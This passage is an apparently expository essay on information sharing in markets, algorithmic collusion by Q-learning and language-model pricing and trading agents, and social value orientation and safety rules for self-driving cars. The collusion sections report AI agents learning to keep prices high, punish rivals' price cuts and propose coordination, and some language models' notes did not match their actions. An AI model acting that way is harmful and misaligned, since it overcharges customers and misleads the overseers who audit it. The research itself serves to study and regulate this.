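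But firm 2 can infer from firm 1's silence that demand is strong, so it produces 6 units, just as if firm 1 had told it. Firm 1 earns 20 on average instead of the 25 it could have earned by committing to secrecy. Economists call this unravelling. If the firms competed on price, firm 1 would instead reveal strong demand, and firm 2 would take silence as a sign of weak demand.

Unravelling can fail if the rival isn't sure that the firm has any data to reveal. It also fails if the firm can't prove its report. Firm 1 would then always claim that demand was weak, and firm 2 would ignore it, as with other cheap talk. Firm 1 would go back to earning 25, so it would be better off being unable to prove anything.

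If a program that handles a firm's data never reports demand, the firm's information about demand stays hidden only if rivals know the firm won't override the program when sharing would benefit the firm.

### How a trader profits from hiding what it knows

A trader who knows that a share is worth more than its price wants to buy it before anyone else finds out, but a large order can reveal the information. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) shows how much such a trader should buy.

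His model has three kinds of participant. An insider knows what the share will be worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. Market makers, who stand ready to trade with everyone, see only the total of all orders, so they can't tell the insider's order from the rest. Competition between market makers drives the price to their best estimate of the share's value.

Suppose the share is worth 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the noise traders' net order averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. In equilibrium, the market makers set a price of

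100 + 0.005 × (net order)

If the insider knows that the share is worth 110 and buys x shares, its expected profit is

(10 − 0.005x) × x

which is highest at x = 1,000. It expects to pay 105 per share and earn 5,000. If it bought 2,000 shares, it would push the expected price up to 110 and earn nothing. If it announced what it knew and the market makers believed it, the price would jump to 110 before it could buy.

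The market makers' rule is consistent with this behaviour. The insider buys or sells 100 shares for each unit by which the share is mispriced, so its orders vary as much as the noise traders' do. A net order to buy 1,000 shares therefore contains, on average, 500 from the insider, which implies the share is worth 105.

The insider earns an average of 5,000 over all possible values of the share. Since the market makers break even, the noise traders lose the same amount. If noise trading doubled, the insider would trade and earn twice as much, and the price would be just as informative. Kyle calls noise trading "camouflage". In a single round of trading, the insider's order halves the market makers' uncertainty, measured by variance. With many rounds, the insider trades gradually, and by the end the price reflects everything the insider knows.

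### When a less informed trader shares

Investors do talk to each other about shares, which seems to conflict with Kyle's model. In *Information Sharing in Financial Markets*, Goldstein, Xiong and Yang (2023) extended the model to two informed investors, one who knows the share's value exactly and one who has only a noisy estimate. They found that only the less informed investor chooses to share information.

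The less informed investor gains because the better informed one can now see its mistakes. If the less informed investor's estimate is too high, it buys too much and pushes up the price. The better informed investor knows this, so it buys less or sells, which keeps the price down for both. The less informed investor can therefore trade more aggressively.

With the same numbers as before and an estimate whose error varies as much as the share's value, their model gives these average profits.

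| | No sharing | Less informed investor shares |
|---|---|---|
| Better informed investor | 3,877 | 3,716 |
| Less informed investor | 861 | 1,143 |
| Noise traders | −4,738 | −4,859 |

The investor who receives the estimate ends up worse off. Its rival trades more, and the market makers respond to the extra informed trading by moving the price further for each order, which also hurts the noise traders. The recipient would do better if it could commit to ignoring the estimate, but once it has the estimate, using it is profitable.

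### Why a willing counterpart is a warning

Kyle's insider needs noise traders to profit. Without them, anyone asked to trade would wonder what the other side knew. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* that under certain conditions this suspicion prevents all trade based on private information.

The paper illustrates the idea with a bet between two people. In a version about grain, two traders bet on whether the price will rise or fall, which depends partly on which of five weather patterns occurs. Both traders know the probabilities.

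| Weather pattern | Price goes up | Price goes down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Trader A wins 1 dollar from trader B if the price goes up and pays B 1 dollar if it goes down. A can learn from its forecast only whether the pattern is in the group {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. B can learn from its own forecast only whether the pattern is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}.

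Suppose pattern 3 occurs. A knows that the pattern is 3 or 4, which gives a two in three chance that the price will rise. B knows that the pattern is 2 or 3, which gives a two in three chance that the price will fall, so both think the bet favours them.

But B would refuse the bet if it saw pattern 1, because the price would probably go up. So if A's forecast was "1 or 2" and B accepted, A would know that the pattern was 2 and that it would probably lose. A should therefore refuse whenever its forecast is "1 or 2". By the same reasoning, B should refuse whenever its forecast is "4 or 5". When A's forecast is "3 or 4" and B accepts, A can conclude that the pattern is 3. The odds are then even, so anyone who dislikes risk at all will decline.

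The general result, known as the no-trade theorem, has four main conditions:

- The traders don't like risk for its own sake.
- They have already made every trade that would benefit someone without harming anyone else.
- They agree on how to interpret new information, even if they started with different beliefs.
- It is common knowledge that everyone accepts the trade, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

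If these conditions hold, new private information can't produce a trade that anyone strictly prefers to not trading. The price may still change to reflect the information, but nobody profits from it.

Real traders exchange a great many shares, so at least one condition must often fail. Some people probably overestimate the accuracy of their own forecasts, like the naive traders who each think they have a two in three chance of winning. But the second condition can also fail, and then even rational traders can both gain.

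### What both sides can gain from a trade

Hedging, or trading to reduce a risk, can benefit both sides. Suppose grain will cost either 80 or 120 a tonne at harvest. A farmer fears the low price and a miller fears the high one. If they agree now on 100, both are protected, and neither needs a better forecast than the other.

Sharing a forecast can destroy this gain. If both sides learn beforehand that the price will be 120, the farmer won't accept 100, and neither side can insure against a price they already know. They may both prefer to sign before the forecast arrives.

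People also trade because they need cash or have cash to invest. Suppose a pension fund has to sell 1,000 shares to pay its members. In the Kyle example, the sale lowers the expected price to 95 and costs the fund 5,000, because the market makers suspect that the seller knows something bad. If the fund could prove that it had no inside information, the market makers would pay 100.

This is a reason to announce some trades in advance, a practice known as sunshine trading. The announcement has to be credible, since an insider would also want to be mistaken for a pension fund. A fund that follows a published rule, such as holding the shares in a particular index, is more likely to be believed.

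The announcement can harm other noise traders. Suppose half of the noise trading, measured by variance, becomes identifiable. The insider has less unidentified trading in which to hide its orders, so its average profit falls from 5,000 to about 3,540. But the market makers now move the price 41% further for each unidentified order. Together, the noise traders who don't announce their orders used to lose 2,500 and now lose the whole 3,540.

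Some trading venues instead reduce costs by hiding orders. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) asks whether markets can work well without participants revealing everything they know and want. She simulated a dark pool, which keeps orders hidden until they trade. The traders' total welfare was 17% higher than on an exchange where everyone could see the waiting orders. The simulation used one set of assumptions about how traders value waiting, so it doesn't settle which design is better in general.

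### A car's position and a trader's forecast

At the blind crossing, vehicle A's position was worth more to A when B knew it, because B responded by braking, as A wanted.

Kyle's insider, by contrast, earns 5,000 if the market makers don't know its forecast and nothing if they do, because they then raise the price it has to pay. A trading agent that shared its data as freely as a car sends its position would therefore give away its owner's profit. The insider's secrecy also harms third parties, costing the noise traders 5,000, whereas A's message protects its passengers and any pedestrian nearby.

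Traders who have reason to keep information secret before they trade may want to share it afterward. Goldstein and colleagues note that earlier research explains why investors who have bet on a falling price may publish what they know. These investors profit sooner if everyone else believes them.

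## Pricing and trading algorithms that learn not to compete

Competitors can hold back from competing without exchanging private information. The two shops that meet every week, for example, can both keep their prices high because each fears retaliation. This is tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices or profits above the competitive level without an agreement.

Sellers are thought to find it hard to avoid competing without talking to each other. Programs that learn by trial and error may manage it, possibly without their owners knowing. Automated pricing is already common. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which more than a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. Firms rarely disclose how their software works, so most of the evidence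 comes from simulations.

### How a Q-learning program sets a price

Q-learning is one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in, such as the prices that both shops charged last week, and a column for each price it could charge now. Each entry estimates the total profit that would follow from charging that price in that situation, with later profits counting for less. The program repeats four steps:

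1. It finds the row for the current situation.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest entry in that row, but sometimes picks a price at random to see what happens. These experiments become rarer over time.
3. It receives its profit and sees which row it is in next.
4. It updates the entry for the price it charged, using the formula below.

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the next row)

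The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate, and δ sets how much future profit counts. In the pricing game, the two sellers earn 3 each at high prices, and a seller that undercuts the other earns 5. In this example, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. After a week of high prices, shop X's entries are 29 for pricing high and 28 for pricing low. X randomly tries the low price and earns 5.

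If Y has usually retaliated in the past, the best entry in X's next row might be only 15. The entry for the low price then falls to

0.9 × 28 + 0.1 × (5 + 0.9 × 15) = 27.05

If Y has usually ignored price cuts, the next row might be worth 29, which would raise the entry for undercutting to 28.31. After a few more trial price cuts, X would switch to undercutting. The program can therefore learn to avoid a price war without any concept of what a price war is.

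Because Y is learning too, the profit X earns at each price keeps changing. Under certain conditions, Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy when a program faces a fixed environment, but there is no such guarantee when two programs learn against each other.

### What the pricing programs learned

Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market, at first with two identical firms. Each program chose between 15 prices and remembered only the last round, so its table of learned values had 225 rows, one for each pair of prices the two firms could have set, and 3,375 entries. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them anything about the market or instructed them to collude.

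A profit index compares the result with two benchmarks:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when the firms earn the profit of the single-round Nash equilibrium and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist would. For the two sellers, those profits are 1 and 3, so an average profit of 2.5 gives an index of 0.75.

The programs typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but far above the competitive one. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Collusion weakened as the number of firms grew, but it remained substantial with three or four. It also persisted when the firms differed and when the market changed randomly.

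Tran and Yu (2026) repeated the experiment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* and measured a profit index of 0.86. When they forced one firm to cut its price, its rival cut by 1.3 times as much in the next round, and the first firm ended up losing money.

Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds because the program updates only one entry at a time. A shop that changed its price every hour would need almost 23 years for 200,000 rounds. Prices started rising much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulator first. But Calvano and colleagues accept that the speed of learning is still an open issue.

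### What informed traders gain by holding back

In a financial market, trading cautiously on private information is the equivalent of charging a high price. Suppose two insiders, rather than one, know the share's value in Kyle's model, and all the other numbers stay the same.

| | Insiders compete | Insiders act as one |
|---|---|---|
| Each insider's order if the share is worth 110 | 707 | 500 |
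| Expected price if the share is worth 110 | 106.67 | 105 |
| Each insider's average profit | 2,357 | 2,500 |
| Noise traders' average loss | 4,714 | 5,000 |
| Reduction in market makers' uncertainty | 67% | 50% |

When both insiders hold back, they earn 6% more, and the extra money comes from the noise traders. The price also carries less information about the share's true value. Liquidity, meaning how easily people can trade without moving the price, falls because the market makers move the price 6% further for each share ordered.

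Each insider still has an incentive to trade more. If one orders 500 shares, the other can expect to earn 2,813 by ordering 750, which leaves the first with 1,875. So something has to keep both of them from placing larger orders.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the insiders with Q-learning programs that trade a new asset in every round. Each program receives the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price, but not the other programs' orders. The programs consistently earned more than they would have by competing, and the researchers found two reasons why.

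### Restraint through punishment

Under a price-trigger strategy, each trader places small orders as long as the last price moved only moderately in response to news. If the price moved a lot, somebody probably traded aggressively, so everyone trades aggressively for a while. Traders keep their orders small to avoid losing the extra profit they make when everyone does so.

This works only if the price is a good clue to what the other traders did. In the example, an insider that orders 750 shares instead of 500 raises the expected price by 1.25. The noise traders' orders typically move the price by about 5 in either direction, so a single price is weak evidence of whether anyone cheated.

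Reducing noise trading would not help in Kyle's model, because the insiders would also trade less and the remaining noise trades would still move the price by about 5.

Dou and colleagues therefore add investors who ignore news and buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above. Their market maker also tries to avoid holding a large stock of the asset. When there are many investors who ignore news, the price depends more on how much they will absorb and less on what the market maker infers from the orders. A trigger works only when there are many of these investors and little noise trading, because the price then reveals aggressive trading clearly enough.

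The programs reach this pattern without understanding it. Early on, they all experiment so much that each faces opponents trading mostly at random, which makes large orders look best. When they all then trade aggressively, the estimated value of large orders falls. Occasional experiments show that small orders do better in rounds that follow a moderate price movement. Small orders cause further moderate movements, so the programs keep placing them. After a large movement, the programs still find aggressive trading most profitable.

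### Restraint through a shared mistake

When prices reveal too little for punishment to work, the programs can still learn to trade cautiously through what Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Suppose the share is worth 110 and a program buys 1,000 shares while noise traders also happen to be buying heavily. The price jumps above 110 and the program makes a loss, so it lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders and stops placing them. Because it no longer places large orders, it rarely gets the results that would correct the estimate, even though the loss was bad luck.

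The program soon corrects the opposite mistake, overvaluing the large order. If noise traders happen to sell, the order looks better than it is, so the program repeats it and learns its true value. Bad luck affects small orders less because the same price jump costs less on fewer shares. Over time, the programs discard too many aggressive orders and too few cautious ones.

Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". According to an earlier version of the paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, widespread AI-powered trading can reduce both market liquidity and the information in prices.

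Tran and Yu's tests support the second mechanism more clearly than the first. Their Q-learning traders moved 86% of the way from competitive order sizes to those of a cartel, a group of competitors that acts like a monopolist. Yet when the researchers forced one program to trade more, the other did not react, and the first gained 23% of a round's competitive profit. Programs set to maximize only the current round's profit placed even smaller orders, although the threat of later punishment could not have influenced them. The bias disappeared when the researchers also updated the programs' estimates for orders they had not placed.

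With a tenth as much noise, the rival did respond, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. This doesn't contradict Dou and colleagues, because Tran and Yu used the original Kyle market, which lacks the investors who ignore news, and price triggers are not expected to work there.

### Whether to call it collusion

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues themselves deny any agreement, communication or intent. That is a fair complaint about the ordinary meaning of the word, but using a different word would not change how much the noise traders lose.

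Economists disagree about whether the programs keep prices high because rivals would punish undercutting or because the programs have learned badly. Calvano and colleagues count only the first as collusion. They argue that firms would soon replace programs that fail badly at maximising profit, so regulators should worry less about high prices caused by poor learning.

That argument seems to overlook the fact that programs sharing a mistake can all earn more than programs that compete correctly. An owner who looks only at profits has little reason to suspect a problem, even if its own program could earn more by undercutting rivals.

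*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows how pricing programs can learn not to compete in a prisoner's dilemma, even when they have no memory of past moves and so cannot punish each other. Suppose both programs price high and estimate that this earns them 3. One experiments with the low price, earns 5 and switches. The other soon switches too, and with both pricing low, their estimates for the low price fall towards 1. Neither has tried the high price often enough since then to learn that it earns nothing when the other prices low. Both still estimate that it earns about 3, so they return to it, and the cycle repeats.

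In spontaneous coupling, two pricing programs experiment independently, but their mistakes are linked because each one's profit depends on both prices. The coupling arises because a program updates its profit estimates much more slowly for prices it rarely charges than for prices it charges often. If the programs update all their estimates equally fast, for example because the marketplace provides data on what each price would have earned, the coupling disappears and they learn to compete.

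Other critics attribute the cooperation to a lack of experimentation. In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, Lillo and Macrì (2026) review work which found that simple programs get stuck cooperating when they stop exploring too soon, while more sophisticated ones do not. Replying to one critique in *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argue that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion, and that the critics' programs explored mechanically.

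Both sides can be right about different markets. Q-learners punish price cuts in the pricing game but not in Tran and Yu's ordinary trading market.

High prices may also depend on the programs being alike. Most experiments give every firm the same learning rate and schedule for experimenting. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, found that when these settings differ, it is hard for every firm to earn more than it would by competing. However, they restored high profits with a slightly more complex program that also learns to model its rivals, so differences between firms offer customers only limited protection.

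The same paper points out that programs lose profit while they learn. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma, a program that experimented less and did not always reach the best outcome still earned about 17% more over a million rounds than one that reached it slowly. A firm that cares about its profits during training may therefore choose settings that make full collusion less likely.

### Selling shares without racing

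Two 2026 studies look for punishment in markets more realistic than a two-price game. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) studies order execution, the task of selling a large holding by a deadline without pushing the price down too far. Two programs each had to sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps. Every sale lowers the price for later sales, so each program gains by selling before the other. In the Nash equilibrium both rush to sell, though both would do better if each sold 10 units per step.

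The researchers trained ten pairs of programs, using neural networks instead of tables. In every pair, both programs sold more slowly at the start than in the equilibrium and had lower costs, though not as low as if both had sold at a steady rate. Lillo and Macrì had found a similar result with a different learning method. The people who buy from the programs pay more than they would have if the programs had raced to sell.

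Koulouris and Campajola then forced one program to make a different first trade, which would have been profitable if the other had carried on as usual. But the other program sold faster over the next four steps, and the deviating program lost more than it had gained in all 10,000 test cases. The punishment cost the other program almost nothing on average, but it was not simply the most profitable response, because some nearby selling plans would have earned that program more while hurting the deviating program less.

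This is good evidence of punishment, but it is weaker than the number of test runs suggests. The 500 runs for each pair were almost identical, so they add little to the evidence from the ten trained pairs. The researchers also removed nearly all random price movements, which makes another program's trades unusually easy to detect, and they tested only one kind of deviation.

### Electricity bids

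Power companies compete by telling the grid operator the price they want for their electricity. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulated four generators that learned how much to bid above their costs. They tested 18 markets, varying the level of demand, the differences in cost and whether the power lines had limited capacity. Prices rose furthest above the competitive level when line capacity was limited, because some customers then depended on a particular generator.

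The researchers tested three of the most suspicious markets more closely. In two of them, when one generator started maximising its immediate profit, its rivals lowered their bids, which cut into that profit, and later returned to their earlier bids. In one of these markets, a generator left the punishing to the other two, which is another case of free-riding. In the third market, prices were high but no generator punished the deviation, so the researchers attributed the high prices to market power (a generator's ability to charge more because customers have few alternatives).

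They then retrained the programs with almost no memory and little concern for future profit. The punishment disappeared, but bids did not consistently fall. In these markets, preventing collusion might do little for customers, who would benefit more from extra power lines or generators. The researchers chose the three markets because they looked suspicious, so the study doesn't show how often learning leads to punishment.

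### Language models as sellers

Earlier tests reported that language-model sellers keep prices high and divide markets among themselves. Tran and Yu argue that high prices alone cannot show whether anyone enforces them. They copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and compare the rival's later prices in the two versions. Both versions use the same random numbers, so any difference should come from the price cut.

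Researchers trained small open models, mostly one with 0.6 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. Before training, that model set prices so high that it earned less than it would have at competitive prices. When trained against copies of itself, it learned to add a fixed amount to its cost, which kept prices close to the competitive level. It learned not to undercut a tit-for-tat rival, and to match the price cuts of a rival that repeatedly undercut it.

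The researchers then paired each of the last two models with a copy of itself. The table shows the results from one training run for each. The gain is the total over nine rounds, in units of one round's competitive profit.

| Trained against | Profit compared with competition | Response to a 10% price cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1.50 times | None | +0.39 |
| A rival that undercuts | 1.49 times | Matches it in full | −0.18 |

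Both pairs charge twice their cost, about 36% above the competitive price, so customers fare equally badly. But in the tit-for-tat pair, either owner could make more money by lowering its price, so the high prices would probably not last once an owner noticed. In the other pair, the matching response makes a 10% cut unprofitable.

Even that enforcement was weak. It appeared in only four of nine training runs, and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. None of the language models learned on its own to start the costly price war that would have stopped its rival from undercutting it. The main model tried such a war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 opportunities per run, too rarely to learn that it would be profitable. Q-learners discovered this strategy in 49 of 50 runs, but needed 30 times as much experience.

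The researchers also tested larger models that received instructions but no training in the market. Of nine such pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. The models' written notes did not reliably match their behaviour. Several open models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated. In the trading market, one model proposed acting together in about 80% of its messages, but it never threatened its partner or responded when the partner traded more.

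These results are only partly reassuring. The trained models were tiny, and the researchers tested frontier models only from OpenAI. They warn against treating the results as evidence that deployed systems are safe. The matching response emerged from training that rewarded only profit, and it kept prices high only when the model competed against a copy of itself. Competing firms could create that situation by accident if they all deployed the same model.

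### Evidence from petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market is a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Margins rose after stations appeared to adopt pricing software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where just two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

Grondin and colleagues object that such studies can't distinguish collusion from better pricing. A station that buys new software may simply forecast demand more accurately. The pattern among pairs of stations counts against this explanation, since better forecasts should help a station even when its rival has not adopted the software. The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers had to infer from price movements which stations used the software and could not see how it worked.

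### Why the law looks for an agreement

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty also prohibits "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. A shop that watches its rival's public prices and decides alone what to charge breaks neither rule, even if both shops end up charging high prices. Without this limit, courts would have to decide the right price, and they might punish firms for responding sensibly to the market.

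Exchanging private information is riskier, because firms that compete on price can gain from it at their customers' expense. European authorities can treat an exchange of sensitive information as a concerted practice even if nobody promises to act on it. American courts can treat it as evidence of an agreement to fix prices, or as an unlawful agreement in itself if it harms competition.

Competitors that use the same pricing software can, in effect, exchange information through it. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that the software drew on private data from competing landlords and helped them keep rents high. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would stop RealPage from using competing landlords' current private data to recommend rents. Also in 2025, California passed a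 law aimed at shared pricing algorithms across industries, and New York passed one for residential rents.

According to Grondin and colleagues, the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two main American competition authorities, argued in a 2024 brief that existing law also covers rivals who use the same pre-trained algorithm or agree on its settings. In both cases there is a supplier or an agreement to investigate.

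Programs that firms train separately leave no such evidence. They read public prices, their owners never talk, and nobody intends the result. Dou and colleagues conclude that current law largely doesn't address this kind of coordination. They find the problem particularly difficult in financial markets, where some communication between traders is legal and useful but hard to distinguish from manipulation.

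*Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) calls for lawyers, economists and computer scientists to work out a change of policy together. One possibility is to regulate how a program behaves, whether or not its owner agreed with competitors to fix prices. An authority could run a copy of the program in a simulated market, force a rival to cut its price and see whether the program retaliates. This test would require access to the software and a realistic simulation of the market. It would also clear the pair of language models trained against tit-for-tat, which does not retaliate, even though its customers pay just as much as those of the pair that does.

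## Driving systems that take account of other road users

Regulators could limit how a pricing program behaves without changing its goal of making money. Engineers can do the same with a self-driving car, for example by making it keep a minimum distance from the car in front. They can also change the car's goal so that it gives some weight to other people's delays and risks.

### Consideration as an angle

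Psychologists describe the weight a person gives to other people's payoffs as an angle, φ, called social value orientation (SVO). A vehicle with this angle chooses the action with the highest value of

cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × others' payoff

*Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) lists the usual categories of agent, using an angle to represent how an agent weighs its own payoff against others'. At 0° an agent is egoistic and counts only its own payoff. At 45° it is prosocial and counts both equally, and at 90° it is altruistic and counts only the others'. At −45° it is competitive and would accept a small loss to cause someone else a bigger one.

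Suppose a car on a motorway can slow down to let another car merge. Yielding delays the first car by 2 seconds and saves the merging car 6. The first car yields if 6 sin φ is greater than 2 cos φ, so tan φ must be above 1/3 and φ above about 18°.

Whether the car yields depends on which road users count as "others". If slowing down also delays four cars behind by 1 second each, the others gain only 2 seconds in total, and the car yields only if its angle is above 45°. With seven cars behind, the others lose more time than they gain, and the car would not yield at any angle between 0° and 90°. A car that ignored the traffic behind it would still let the merging car in, which would make the group worse off.

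Researchers also define the second payoff in different ways. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) models congestion at a bottleneck and multiplies sin φ by the vehicle's marginal social cost, the delay that one more vehicle adds to traffic. An angle of 30° therefore means something different in that model than in one that counts only the nearest car.

### Estimating how considerate other drivers are

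A self-driving car turning left across traffic must predict whether an oncoming driver will slow down. Schwarting and colleagues cite psychological studies in which about 50% of people are prosocial and about 40% individualistic, so assuming that everyone is selfish would often be wrong.

The system tests several possible angles for the other driver. For each, it predicts the path the driver would take if all the drivers were choosing their best responses to each other. It then compares these predictions with what the driver does and uses the angle that fits best as its estimate.

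The researchers tested this on recordings of 92 merges on US Highway 101. The table shows the squared error in the predicted positions, relative to a model that considers each driver alone.

| Model | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Each driver alone | 1.00 |
| Drivers respond to each other, all egoistic | 0.95 |
| Same, with the best fixed angle | 0.82 |
| Same, with a continually updated angle | 0.75 |

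The paper reports a 25% improvement in squared error, which is about 13% in distance. Squared error fell by about 20% compared with the egoistic model, the fairest baseline for judging social value orientation (SVO). Most of this gain came from allowing a fixed SVO angle other than zero, not from updating the estimate as the cars moved. VentureBeat's *MIT's AI scores driver egotism to make autonomous vehicles more assertive* (2019) reported that the researchers did not yet consider the system robust enough for public roads.

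Merging drivers scored as more competitive than the drivers around them. This may have little to do with their characters, since anyone whose lane is about to end has to push in. The same problem affects *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), which uses the movements of pedestrians and vehicles to calculate their social value orientation (SVO) from moment to moment. A pedestrian who walks slowly because of a bad knee might be scored as generous.

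*SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that a single angle doesn't distinguish selfish drivers from reckless ones, who care little even about their own safety. It also points out that drivers usually can't observe where another vehicle is trying to go, so they can realistically take account of its safety and comfort but not its goals. In the merging example, the car on the motorway would have to guess that yielding saves the other car 6 seconds.

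### Training cars to make room

In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021), Toghi, Valiente and colleagues trained automated cars to make room without relying on human drivers to help, because human drivers vary in how selfish or altruistic they are, and this is hard to know. A follow-up, *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022), argues that relying on human drivers to guide traffic would be unsafe.

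The researchers simulated a motorway with 4 automated cars and 20 human-driven ones, and another car trying to join from a slip road. Cars could not stop, so a car that failed to merge hit the barrier at the end of the slip road. Each automated car's reward combined its own driving performance with the payoffs of other vehicles, plus a large bonus if the merge succeeded. They tested the trained cars in 2,000 new runs.

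When the automated cars took into account only their own interests, or only each other's, a human driver failed to merge in most runs. The next table gives the results for cars that also took human drivers' interests into account.

| Considerate automated cars | Failed merges | Runs with a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All four | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

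In one example, an automated car learned to slow down and then change lane to open a gap, while the others sped up. This held up some of the traffic behind, but both human-driven and automated cars travelled further on average than when the automated cars were egoistic.

The gap between one considerate car and four is large partly because the researchers designed the scenario so that no car could make enough room alone. The bonus for a successful merge also had about ten times as much influence as the other rewards, so it isn't surprising that the cars learned to help. The simulated human drivers follow fixed formulas, so they can't learn to expect help or take advantage of it.

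### Why the best angle lies between the extremes

Toghi and colleagues trained cars with many angles and looked for the one with the fewest crashes and failed merges, giving both equal weight. The best angle was between 0° and 90°. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022), another follow-up, also reports a best angle between these two extremes.

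At 0°, a car gains nothing by helping others merge. At 90°, which is full altruism, it gives no weight to its own speed and smoothness, even though its passengers are road users too and its own driving is what it controls best. This is probably why full altruism did worse, though the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

The earlier example of a navigation app makes the trade-off exact. There, 100 drivers each cross one of two narrow bridges, and an app shows them a link that lets them cross both and avoid the slow wide roads. If x drivers already use the link, one more driver saves 14 − x/10 minutes by joining them, but adds 10 + x/10 minutes in total to other people's trips. A car therefore takes the link if

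cos φ × (14 − x/10) > sin φ × (10 + x/10)

| Angle of every car | Cars using the link | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100 | 41 min |
| 30° | 52 | 35.6 min |
| 45° | 20 | 34.6 min |
| 90° | 0 | 35 min |

At 45°, each car weighs everyone's time equally, including its own, and the right number of cars use the link. Egoistic cars overuse the link, while altruistic cars never use it because they ignore their own savings of up to 14 minutes to spare others a smaller delay.

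Altruism doesn't remove conflict either. At the blind crossing, going first is worth 2 and going second is worth 1. Two altruistic cars would each prefer the other to go first, so they would disagree just as two egoistic cars do. At 45°, neither car would prefer either order, but they would still have to agree on one.

*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a simulation in which cars chose between a short route on which they had to give way and a slightly longer one on which they had priority. Including each automated car's effect on the others in its reward helped the group reach the best solution faster.

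The best angle also depends on how much people value traffic flow relative to safety. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compared several strategies for courtesy. In moderate and heavy traffic, the "egoism" strategy kept traffic moving better than the "altruism" strategy but was less safe.

### Limits that apply whatever the goal

A careful designer wouldn't want safety to depend on choosing the right angle. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed limits that a car must respect whatever it is trying to achieve. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics, starting from five rules:

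1. Never run into the vehicle in front.
2. Don't cut in dangerously.
3. Wait for others to give you right of way, even when it is yours.
4. Take extra care where you can't see far.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing a different one.

For the first rule, the model calculates how far a car must stay behind the one in front. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows, while the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The minimum distance is

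vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and a is its maximum acceleration before it responds. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, and B is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake.

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², minimum braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m before it responds, by which time it has reached 21 m/s. It needs another 55.1 m to stop, while the front car stops in 25 m. The minimum distance is therefore

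10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m

If the gap becomes shorter than this, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to confirm that the rule prevents collisions in a model of one car following another. The proof can't guarantee that a real car's sensors detect the car ahead or that its tyres grip the road.

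The assumptions determine how much room the cars take up. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, the gap would grow to about 65 m. With cars 5 m long, a lane's capacity would fall from about 1,590 cars an hour to 1,020. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should choose the values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about each other.

### What the limits leave undecided

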